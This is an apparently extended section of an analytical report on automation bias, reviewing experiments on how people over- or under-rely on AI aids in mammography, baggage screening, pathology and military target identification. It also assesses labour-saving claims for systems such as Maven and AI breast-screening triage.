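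The extra misses may not all be due to automation bias, though. When an aid leaves a case unmarked, a good reader should demand stronger evidence before reporting it. Even the ideal analyst in the launcher example therefore misses more of the launchers in unflagged images than she would without an aid. Comparing aided with unaided readers on the aid's failures cannot separate these misses, which come with using the aid well, from over-reliance. In Alberdi's experiment, the readers had also learned to expect a better aid than the one they got. The result is strong evidence that people can fail to adjust when an aid gets worse without warning, and weaker evidence that they misuse one that performs as usual.

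Even without an aid, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop searching too soon. Both students and professional mammographers do this. Patterson and Kunar (2024) summarise Melina Kunar's earlier experiments with software that marks suspected cancers in *The message matters*. Correct marks reduced misses, but when the software failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong area, people missed more cancers than they did with no aid. The marks drew people's attention even when the researchers had told them to ignore the marks, which laziness does not easily explain.

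The bright mark itself may have caused the problem by drawing the eye to one place and away from others. Patterson and Kunar tested this by replacing the mark with a written message beside the image. In four experiments, 152 people recruited through a university panel each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer pasted in by the researchers. The message was right about two-thirds of the time. It flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images, so its positive predictive value was 18%. About one in 19 unflagged images contained a cancer.

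Over-reliance still occurred, so eye-catching marks can't be the only cause. People missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely") and when it appeared only on suspicious images. Explicitly labeling the other images as clear seems to make people miss more cancers.

In the simulated baggage-screening study mentioned with the formal models, people made too little use of an aid that was right 93% of the time. This appears to conflict with the mammogram findings, in which people relied on the aid too much.

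The researchers reached different conclusions largely because they made different comparisons. Kunar and Alberdi compared people with and without the aid in cases where it failed. The baggage researchers compared people with an ideal user across all cases. The same person can fall short on both comparisons. People who shift their threshold only half as far as they should, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did, don't get the full benefit of the aid, but they still miss more when it gives no alert than people without an aid. A researcher could call this behaviour over-reliance or under-use, depending on the comparison. To show over-reliance in the sense that matters here, the researcher would have to show that people shifted their threshold further than an ideal user would.

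Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, varied how an aid presented its advice about subway luggage. One version displayed "Danger" or "Safe". Another added the intermediate grades "Warning" and "Possible safe". When the aid was right 90% of the time, people using the graded version had a sensitivity (d') of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. People using the plain version slightly outperformed the aid. In theory, the intermediate grades should have helped, because a plain yes or no hides borderline cases.

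Only six students worked at each level of reliability, so the result needs replication before anyone uses it to redesign a checkpoint. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, reasoning that he must have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. That reasoning is odd, because a whole group in the study turned out to be less sensitive than the aid.

A third version acted as a filter, hiding every bag that the aid had judged safe. Students whose aid was right 70% of the time disliked this and wanted to check the "safe" bags themselves. Those whose aid was right 90% of the time gave the filter their highest ratings, although it would still have hidden about 3 of every 30 forbidden items from them, with no chance to find them.

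### False alarms and misses change different habits

People adjust to an aid as they learn what mistakes it makes. Frequent false alarms give them reason to doubt its flags, which lowers compliance, while frequent misses give them reason to search the unflagged cases, which lowers reliance on the aid's silence. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) describes two experiments designed around this distinction, in which people navigated a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems.

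A false alarm is usually more noticeable than a miss, because the operator checks and finds nothing wrong, while a miss may pass without anyone realising. The two kinds of error might therefore change behaviour differently only because one is easier to notice. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made both kinds equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss or to raise false alarms.

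People still complied more with alarms from the aid that tended to miss events, and relied more on silence from the aid that tended to raise false alarms. Their trust ratings fell by similar amounts with both aids, even though one had changed how people responded to alarms and the other how they responded to silence.

The training experiment by Bahner and colleagues fits this well. Participants who had seen the aid miss faults during training kept a closer watch for faults it didn't announce, and they made fewer omission errors. They did not become any more careful about its diagnoses, and they made just as many commission errors. Seeing one kind of failure taught them about that kind and no other. (Whether training of this sort is a practical remedy is a matter for the later section on ways to keep people checking.)

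In triage, the operator sees the aid's false alarms but seldom its misses. If she learns from the errors she notices, she will come to doubt the aid's flags, even though they catch most of the real cases, and will keep trusting the aid when it flags nothing. Jackson's participants could correct how much they relied on the absence of a flag because the experiment showed them the aid's misses.

### Busy operators and difficult checks

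Skitka's students had three tasks at once, and Manzey's had to log carbon dioxide levels and answer a communications signal while they dealt with faults. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which links complacency to handling several tasks at once and adds that simple practice does not overcome it. But mammogram readers are also affected, even though they have only one task.

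David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the evidence on automation bias in 2017. As Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) summarise the research in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the bias also appears when people have only one task, which suggests that the difficulty of verifying the aid's output may be a cause. If so, being busy and having a difficult check would both lead to automation bias by leaving a person with too little attention for the evidence.

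Manzey's records give this idea some direct support. Students made 97.6% of the necessary checks for simple faults, 93.1% for moderately complex ones and 91.1% for the hardest. Those whose aid would also carry out the repair skipped the most checks on the hardest faults. They opened the readings but tended to omit the test interventions that would have distinguished two possible faults. The differences are small, but the students were well trained and had been told to check. The annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite also supports the idea.

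Rosbach and colleagues studied how time pressure affects experts using modern AI. They asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The pathologists judged 20 images on their own and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. Half the judgements in each round had a time limit.

The AI improved the pathologists' estimates overall. In about 7% of cases, a pathologist changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing bad advice. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the pathologists relied more on the AI. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

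That 7% is not directly comparable with the 43% of Manzey's students who followed a wrong diagnosis, or the 65% of wrong recommendations that Skitka's students followed. Skitka and Manzey counted how often people followed the aid when it was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues counted only the cases in which someone had already reached the right answer alone and then abandoned it. Their count leaves out anyone who would have found the right answer but never looked for it because the aid had supplied another. It therefore isolates one part of automation bias, which is probably the smaller part in triage.

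The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues treat this as anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to a number one has seen. They also note that giving equal weight to independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational, so the anchoring may be less of a fault than it sounds. All the pathologists worked alone first and with the AI second, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

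In another recent experiment, the aid's benefit outweighed the errors attributed to automation bias. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. That would be a little under 2% of all readings, compared with a total error rate of nearly 13% without AI.

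### How well students stand in for operators

Many of the people in these experiments were students working for course credit or a small payment, and their mistakes harmed no one. Some professionals with real responsibilities may check more, but the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were professionals, and so were Alberdi's readers. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with simulated icing. Aids that identified the type of icing helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, and worse still if the aid also recommended a response.

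Experience doesn't consistently protect people from over-reliance. It reduced the pathologists' dependence on AI, but Alberdi and colleagues cite a study of spelling and grammar software in which the more skilled writers suffered more from the errors the software failed to mark. Skilled writers can catch more errors on their own, so they lose more when they stop checking.

The failure rates are a bigger obstacle to applying these results. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, Patterson and Kunar's on a third of images, and Alberdi's on two-thirds of the cancers. Researchers need many failures to collect enough data. But people who keep meeting failures learn to expect them, and Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment that a failure affects people more strongly than a run of good performance. Operators whose aid almost never fails could well be less watchful than the students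 were. Their higher stakes would make them more watchful, and no laboratory experiment can show which effect is stronger.

Cases also come much faster in a laboratory. Skitka's students had something to respond to every 40 seconds on average. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 satellite images in the earlier example would come across a launcher about once every 100 minutes.

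## Experiments with military tasks and military personnel

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students doing tasks with no military content. Some researchers have instead given civilians a military task or recruited cadets, soldiers and pilots.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

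Participants first learned three features that distinguish the two kinds of aircraft: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten test pictures, with either seven or ten seconds for each. The features were only partly hidden in the first five, while the last five were harder and some hid one feature completely.

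After participants gave each first answer, a "team member" recommended an identification. The survey randomly described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. Participants saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In one of the nine conditions, they received no advice and their first answer was final.

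Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by asking what they knew, had heard and had used. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that people with the least background switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their account, novices are averse to AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about the right amount.

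The switching rates alone can't support that account. About half the advice was right, so many of the switches were improvements. Under the theory, a rate of 20% also counts as aversion and a rate of 16% as good judgement, but the rates themselves give no basis for that distinction. Few participants were at the expert end of the curve, as only 25 of the 9,016 answered both questions about AI correctly.

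An analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring judgement. Among people who did badly in practice, it compares switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. The share of corrections rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%. People with more AI background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, at least when they were unsure of themselves.

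Many participants had reason to be unsure of their answers, since the average score on the practice pictures was 53% and guessing would have given 50%. According to the formal models, someone who can only guess should follow any adviser who seems competent. Participants had been told that some advisers were extensively trained, and the descriptions gave no hint that the advice was as likely to be wrong as right. Some of the apparent automation bias may therefore have been a reasonable response by people who couldn't do the task.

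### The same test at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 45% of those invited completed the survey. The comparison group was 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

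The researchers thought the cadets might do better or worse. Officers under pressure to act quickly might defer to a machine, but training in decision-making and AI might make them more careful.

For the main comparison, they used only the five easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to identify the aircraft themselves.

| | Matched public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
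| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as counted | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The first set of error rates is about half the second because the two have different denominators. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but judging by the totals, they appear to have counted every easier trial with AI advice. Each person saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 702 people should have had about 1,560 such trials and 236 cadets about 524, which are close to the reported totals. Advice that was right half the time would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these trials.

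If so, the advice was correct in about half the counted trials, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in those. Dividing the public's 143 errors by the remaining trials, roughly 796, gives 18%, and dividing the cadets' 20 errors by 258 gives 8%. The statistical model's figures of 18.2% and 8.3% are the better guide to how often wrong advice misled people, because the model uses only trials with wrong advice. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background in and beliefs about AI.

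The published rates understate how often people abandoned a correct answer after wrong AI advice, because they include trials in which the participant's first answer was already wrong. If first answers were about as accurate as the practice answers, wrong advice contradicted a correct answer in roughly half of the public's trials and three-quarters of the cadets'. In those trials, the public would have abandoned a correct answer about 35% of the time and the cadets about 10%. This estimate is rough because the test pictures were harder than the practice ones, but it suggests that the published rates may understate the gap between the two groups.

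A bigger problem with the figures for algorithm aversion is that the study counted every failure to switch. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept her own would apparently count as averse to algorithms. This is how both groups could come close to the highest possible score, which was about 50% if only half the counted trials had correct advice. The 718 cases among the public can't all be rejections of unwelcome advice, because many of those participants must have been right already.

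The near-identical rates of 45.1% and 44.4% are therefore weak evidence of whether cadets distrust AI as much as civilians do. They also can't support the paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that people may keep their answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI. A fair measure would include only people whose first answer was wrong and whose AI adviser was right.

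The cadets did respond to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, whereas the matched public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was human or AI. This is the best evidence in the study that they were weighing the advice and not simply ignoring it. (The paper's summary tables put overall switching at 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, about twice the rates in its text, and the paper does not explain the difference. The cadets switched less often by either measure.)

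### Whether military education explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in warfighting, decision-making and AI probably made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they can't prove it. Several other explanations are plausible.

The simplest explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public. Assuming no bias toward either answer, those scores correspond to sensitivities (d') of about 1.5 and 0.1. A person who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a reason to reject the AI's answer. Horowitz and Kahn's larger sample fits this explanation, since people who got every practice picture right switched answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right.

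A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But five questions with two possible answers each are a crude test of skill, because a guesser will sometimes score four and a capable person will sometimes score three. The adjustment therefore removes only part of the difference in ability.

The model also gives little evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets. They had a much stronger background in AI than the public, but in the combined data, people with more background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The model fitted only a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn describe. If the cadets' education made the difference, the cause may have been training in careful observation or decision-making, which the study did not measure.

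The cadets and the public are also hard to compare because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. The cadets were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is generally more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points, whereas the public was more likely to agree, by 27 points. The cadets may have learned this scepticism at West Point, or they may have picked it up over those three years, as other young people did.

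Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little, and that the most important difference between the groups was the cadets' training. The first point is fair. The second is doubtful for university students, the relevant group here, and the third assumes what the study was meant to test.

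The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets all attended West Point, in the United States, while the public came from nine countries, and the model comparing them does not adjust for country. West Point selects its students, so cadets might have been more careful than their civilian peers before they arrived. The public scored near chance in untimed practice, which suggests that many of them either didn't understand the task or didn't try very hard.

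The study gives fairly good evidence that bad advice misled this group of cadets less often, although the cadets' figure rests on 20 errors. The study doesn't show why. Researchers could test the effect of education by giving the task to cadets before and after a particular course, with a similar group taking the course later. Testing American students at selective civilian universities in the same month would remove several of the other differences.

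### Aids that can only recognise friends

Researchers studied soldiers' use of automated identification long before the current generation of AI. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) describes two systems designed to reduce fratricide, the killing of soldiers by their own side. A gunner sends a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target, and a returned signal identifies the target as a friend. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied the same problem in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*.

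An identification aid that relies on a reply signal from the target can confirm only that the target is a friend. If no signal comes back, the target may be an enemy or a friend whose equipment is broken or missing. A soldier who trusts the absence of a reply may open fire, whereas an imagery analyst who trusts the absence of a flag does not examine the image.

How far a soldier should trust a missing reply as a sign of an enemy depends on the mix of friends and enemies nearby. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the identification equipment gets no reply from one friend in ten and never gets one from an enemy. Among 50 friends and 50 enemies, 55 people would return no reply, and 5 of them would be friends. Among 90 friends and 10 enemies, 19 people would return no reply, and 9 of them would be friends. A soldier who treated every missing reply as an enemy would be mistaken in 9% of those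 cases in the first group and 47% in the second, although the equipment's error rate is the same in both.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) reports a live-fire experiment with twelve military police soldiers. They used M16 rifles fitted with an identification system that was either 100% or 60% reliable, and wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. The system's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets they shot at, and the size of the effect depended on the goggles. Neither the reliability nor the goggles significantly affected how many enemy targets they missed.

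The soldiers' decisions to shoot evidently depended on the aid's output. Showing that they trusted it too much would require a comparison with an ideal user who had the same view and knew the aid's error rate. The sample of twelve was also small, although each soldier took part in several scenarios. Still, they were serving soldiers firing live ammunition, so the experiment was much closer to military work than a survey about pictures would be.

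### Choosing between a person and a machine

Military operators often receive advice from both people and machines, and the two may disagree. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, studied this in a simulation of close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies on the ground near friendly troops. They recruited 37 student pilots from the French military, aged 20 to 28, and 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons, aged 29 to 46, all of whom had real experience of such missions.

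In each of 64 trials, participants read a description of a target and saw two aerial images of different places. One came from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. The researchers had chosen pairs in which both images fitted the description and were equally convincing. Each source was labelled as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% reliable. Participants had five seconds to choose an image.

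| Share of trials in which participants chose the human controller's image | Student pilots | Operational pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Controller labelled more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both labelled equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| AI labelled more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Both groups usually chose the source with the better label, and the operational pilots did so more consistently. When the labels were equal, the operational pilots clearly preferred the human. The students leaned the same way, but their preference and the difference between the two groups could both have been due to chance. Marchand and colleagues had predicted that the older, more experienced group would prefer the AI.

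They conclude that automation bias was absent, but this is true only in the sense that pilots did not favour a machine over an equally reliable person. The participants couldn't check either image against other evidence, so the experiment shows which source they believed but not whether they would have verified the AI's advice if they could. A pilot who always prefers the human controller may still accept the AI's target without question when no controller is available.

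The preference for a human isn't necessarily a bias either. Operational pilots know what a ground controller does and how controllers tend to fail, but they learn little about an unfamiliar drone from a percentage on a screen. Still, the preference led them to worse choices, at least according to the labels. They chose the controller's image in 28% of trials where the AI had the better label, but chose the AI's image in only 11% of trials where the controller had the better label.

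The West Point cadets, by contrast, treated human and AI advisers almost alike. But they saw only one adviser at a time, whereas the French pilots had to choose between two sources, so a mild preference for people might not have shown up among the cadets.

The French experiment took its design from earlier convoy experiments, in which participants choose a route after a person and an automated tool recommend different ones. Lyons and Stokes published a version in 2012 with 40 people from an air base, 40% of them military. Participants relied more on the tool as the risk increased. Pearson et al. (2016) point out that the sample was small and that the human adviser's recommendations may have been inconsistent, which could have made participants rely more on the tool.

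A later version of the experiment, with 126 participants, had different results. *Differences in trust between human and automated decision aids* (2016) reports that people who saw more risk in the situation trusted the human more, and that trust in the automation fell as workload rose. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded what people chose, while the later finding concerns perceived risk and trust. Even so, they make it hard to claim that danger generally leads people to rely on machines.

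*Leading the Convoy* compares 126 students (average age 19) with 29 special-operations members at a US Army base (average age 38). The special-operations members were significantly more likely to choose the route that neither adviser had recommended. They were also somewhat less likely to follow the automated tool, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The special-operations members also found the task less risky and less demanding than the students did. They may have used their experience to find a better route, or they may have trusted their own judgement too much. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because it is based on whose advice people followed, not on whether they chose the safest route. The two groups differed in age by almost twenty years, so military experience is not the only possible explanation.

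### Whether the cadet study was the first

Kahn and colleagues' description of their results as "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population" is too broad. Marchand and colleagues, who published two years earlier, set out to test automation bias in military pilots. The live-fire experiment had examined how an unreliable aid affects soldiers' decisions more than twenty years before that, and the convoy comparison had recorded how often special-operations members followed an automated tool.

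The cadet study adds a direct count of how often military participants switched to an AI's wrong answer, alongside the same count for civilians. The French experiment couldn't measure this because pilots weren't asked for their own answer before they received advice. Kahn and colleagues also mention work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that some military participants trust AI in principle but are conservative about how armed forces should use and oversee it. People's attitudes don't necessarily predict how they will act when they have seven seconds to identify an aircraft.

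### How far these tasks are from real triage

The aircraft experiments tested AI recommendations but not AI selection of which images people see. Participants saw every aircraft, unlike operators who use a filter, and gave their own answer before receiving any AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The cadets' lower error rate is therefore not evidence that they would open more unflagged images than civilians would.

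Giving an answer before seeing the advice may protect people from bad advice, since they have already looked at the evidence and have a view to defend. The aircraft study therefore has the same limitation as the study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which pathologists also judged the images on their own first.

None of these experiments tested serving targeting staff. The cadets were not yet commissioned officers, and the French participants flew missions but did not sort intelligence as their job. The French and convoy results suggest that older and more experienced people may behave differently from cadets. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their test with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and officers later in their careers.

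The sessions were too short to show how people check an aid towards the end of a shift or after months of using it. Half the cadets finished the survey within 12 minutes, and the French pilots' 64 choices took at most five and a half minutes of decision time. Errors also had no real consequences. The cadets received a small amount of course credit for completing the survey, however many aircraft they got wrong.

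All the participants decided alone, but in practice several people may handle a target before anyone attacks it. A second person could catch the first one's mistake, or each might assume that the other had checked. Marchand and colleagues cite earlier aviation research that found automation bias in crews as well as individuals, so adding people does not reliably prevent it. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation could, through its procedures, tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, which tests of individuals would miss. They suggest team experiments to study this.

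Rare errors are probably the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, while the imagery aid in the report's first example missed one launcher for every 970 unflagged images. At that rate, the cadets' 2,360 trials would have contained two or three misses in total. If a trained analyst spent 30 seconds on each unflagged image, an experiment with realistic error rates would take about eight hours of the analyst's time for each miss.

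## Timed comparisons and simulations of workload

The time an aid saves is easier to measure than its effect on rare errors. A researcher can time people doing the same search with and without the aid, or use old records to work out how many fewer cases people would have had to review with it. But the measured saving depends on what the researcher counts.

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
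| Cases removed | How long people spend on the cases that remain |
| Readings avoided (one person examining one case) | Differences in length between readings, and later work such as follow-up tests |
| Minutes per case | How many cases people still open |
| Decisions per hour | Whether the decisions are right |
| Staff needed | Work that has moved to people outside the unit |
| Waiting time | The total amount of work, which may not change |
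| Felt effort | Hours worked, and errors the operator doesn't notice |

Researchers usually measure perceived workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers can also add a simple secondary task, such as pressing a key when a tone sounds. If people respond slowly to the tone, the main task is probably taking most of their attention.

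Effort and time needn't change together. The students in Skitka's study found the simulated flight just as difficult with the aid as without it. An analyst who rejects one image a second might finish early and still be exhausted.

### A missile-site search in 42 minutes

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) timed a search much like the imagery analyst's. It covered about 94,000 square kilometres of land in south-eastern China, with 16 known missile sites. These sites usually have four to six launch pads in a ring or semicircle, a pattern recognisable from above.

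The researchers trained a neural network on 94 sites elsewhere in China. The network examined 19.7 million overlapping image squares, each 256 metres across, and flagged about 9,300. A second program merged neighbouring flags and discarded isolated ones, which left 2,079 candidates. Four novices and two people with at least 1,000 hours of imagery experience then viewed the candidates one at a time and pressed a key to accept or reject each. For the baseline, three other students searched the whole area by eye.

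| | By eye | Novices with the network | Experienced people with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time | 59.9 hours | 42.3 minutes | 43.0 minutes |
| Sites found by each person, of 16 | 12 to 15 | 11 to 15 | 15 |
| False reports by each person | 0 to 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Average F1 | 90.0% | 89.9% | 96.8% |

F1 combines misses and false reports in one score:

F1 = 2 × correct finds / (2 × correct finds + false reports + misses)

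Someone who finds 15 of the 16 sites and makes one false report has an F1 score of 30/32, or 93.8%. F1 leaves out the empty places that people correctly rejected, which is sensible because a searcher who reported nothing would be right about nearly the whole coast. But it counts a miss and a false report as equally bad, and for a pilot about to fly over a missile site, a miss would be worse.

The almost identical averages of 90.0% and 89.9% are partly luck. Individual scores ranged from 80.0% to 96.8% among those working by eye and from 78.6% to 93.8% among the novices. With so few people and only 16 sites, the study can't show that accuracy was unaffected.

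The claim that the novices were 81 times faster depends on the baseline. The students who searched by eye had 500 to 900 hours of experience mapping from imagery, and their supervisor rated them well above average. The network had skipped some low-resolution images, so Marcum and colleagues deducted 2.7 hours from the students' average. Dividing the remaining 57.2 hours by 42.3 minutes gives 81. Without that deduction, the ratio would be about 59 for the fastest student and about 109 for the slowest, who was also the most accurate.

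The two groups also used different tools. The students searching by eye worked in ordinary mapping software and recorded their own hours, while the novices used a purpose-built web page with keyboard shortcuts and an automatic timer. The web page may explain some of the novices' speed.

All six people who used the network missed the same site. The network had flagged it with 99.999% confidence, but the second program discarded it because no neighbouring squares were flagged. Marcum and colleagues rightly counted it as a miss for everyone, since scoring people only on the candidates they saw would have hidden the loss. All three students who searched by eye found this site. For the people using it, the aid therefore acted as a filter. (The total of 16 is itself a minimum, because a site that everybody overlooked would not count as a miss.)

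The novices averaged 1.2 seconds per candidate, and only one candidate in 139 was real. One novice rejected four real sites on the list. The researchers expected people to fall into repeating the same keystroke, so they included a key for going back.

A glance of this kind isn't verification, because the picture came from imagery the network had already analyzed. If confirming each reported site with other evidence took an hour, each method would need about 16 more hours, and the search with the network would be only about four times as fast.

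The 42 minutes also exclude computing time. Preparing the training data and training the network took about 23 hours, and running it over the area took about 13. The researchers had divided the area into ten squares, and preparing the image files took up to eight more hours for each. A count of human labour can reasonably leave out computing time, but a commander who needs the answer the next day still has to wait for the computing to finish. The comparison also leaves out the time people spent checking the training images. Later searches could reuse the network, so the time spent training it and checking its images matters most for a single search.

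Even within this study, the saving depends on the measure. The network cut the area people had to look at by a factor of about 660 but cut their time by a factor of only 81, because they spent eight times as long on each square kilometre they viewed.

In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched the same area again with a newer network, which left 354 candidates, including all 16 sites. That is 83% fewer than before, but at the novices' pace it would save only another 35 minutes. The reduction may make more difference to how demanding the work feels than to how long it takes. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy could make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, and warn that this many would cause "error fatigue" and turn analysts against the aid.

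### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known claim about military labour savings is that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, matched an Iraq-war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets. The claim appears in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

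Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The interviewees included the two colonels who led the project and employees of companies that helped build the system. She doesn't attribute quotations from the interviews, to protect the interviewees' privacy. She studied how the Army developed Maven and did not set out to test how well it worked.

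The corps worked out how to use Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from basic simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how the corps' software detected training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada, followed by live artillery fire and a bomb drop from a B-52.

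Exercise organisers can know where the practice targets are, so they could count how many the cell found and missed, and how often it chose something else. Probasco gives no such count for either cell in her comparison with Iraq, and she doesn't define "performance", which could mean the number of targets processed or the time taken for each. The claim is therefore evidence that informed people believed the software saved a great deal of labour, but it doesn't show that 20 people made equally accurate decisions.

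The staff count also depends on who is counted as part of the cell. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and their engineers worked alongside soldiers in exercises and on deployments. Some of the labour has moved to these companies, although their software can serve many units at once. Soldiers also switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen, which is good practice, but a cell of 20 would then have to do the algorithm's work by hand.

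Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, each of the 20 people in the cell would have 72 seconds per decision if they all worked separately, and a single commander who had to approve every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each. A June 2023 exercise was named after this goal, but the Field Artillery Association describes it as a test of whether the corps' data was ready, so the name doesn't show that anyone achieved the rate.

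Probasco's comparison gives a ratio of 100 to 1 in staff and doesn't measure time or accuracy, but Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that Maven cut the time needed to "accurately target" by a factor of 100. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. This figure counts targets struck, which also depends on the number of aircraft and munitions available, and it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct.

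### Readings and hours in breast screening

Breast-screening researchers can check accuracy more easily because they have stored images and know which women were later diagnosed with cancer. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every examination. In a retrospective simulation, researchers run an AI system on old examinations and calculate how many of the radiologists' readings it could have replaced.

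Raya-Povedano and Romero-Martín, in *AI-based Strategies to Reduce Workload in Breast Cancer Screening*, did this in 2021 with their colleagues, using 15,987 paired examinations from Córdoba in Spain. Each pair consisted of a standard digital mammogram, which is a flat picture, and a tomosynthesis scan, which shows the breast as a stack of thin slices. In the simulation, AI alone cleared the least suspicious examinations. It also recalled women for further tests if their examinations looked highly suspicious to the AI but radiologists had not recalled them. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, gives the results of moving from standard mammograms without AI to tomosynthesis with it:

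| | Mammograms, all read twice | Tomosynthesis with AI triage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 31,974 | 8,830 | −72% |
| Radiologists' hours | 222 | 156 | −30% |
| Share of cancers detected | 67.3% | 84.1% | +25% |
| Share of women recalled | 5.1% | 3.7% | −27% |

(AuntMinnie labels the readings as images, but 31,974 is exactly twice the number of examinations.)

The number of readings fell far more than the hours spent reading because the two columns use different imaging methods. The figures work out to about 25 seconds per mammogram and 64 seconds per tomosynthesis scan, which contains many more images. When the researchers compared AI triage with double reading on the same type of scan, readings fell by 71.5% for mammograms and 72.4% for tomosynthesis.

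We can use these reading times to estimate the hours for other baselines, assuming that the average reading stays the same length. Reading every tomosynthesis scan twice would take about 565 hours, so a clinic that already uses tomosynthesis would save about 409 hours by adding AI. A clinic that added AI but kept using mammograms would go from 222 hours to about 63, saving 159. A clinic that switched from mammograms to tomosynthesis and added AI would save only 66 hours, because tomosynthesis scans take longer to read and would use up much of the time saved.

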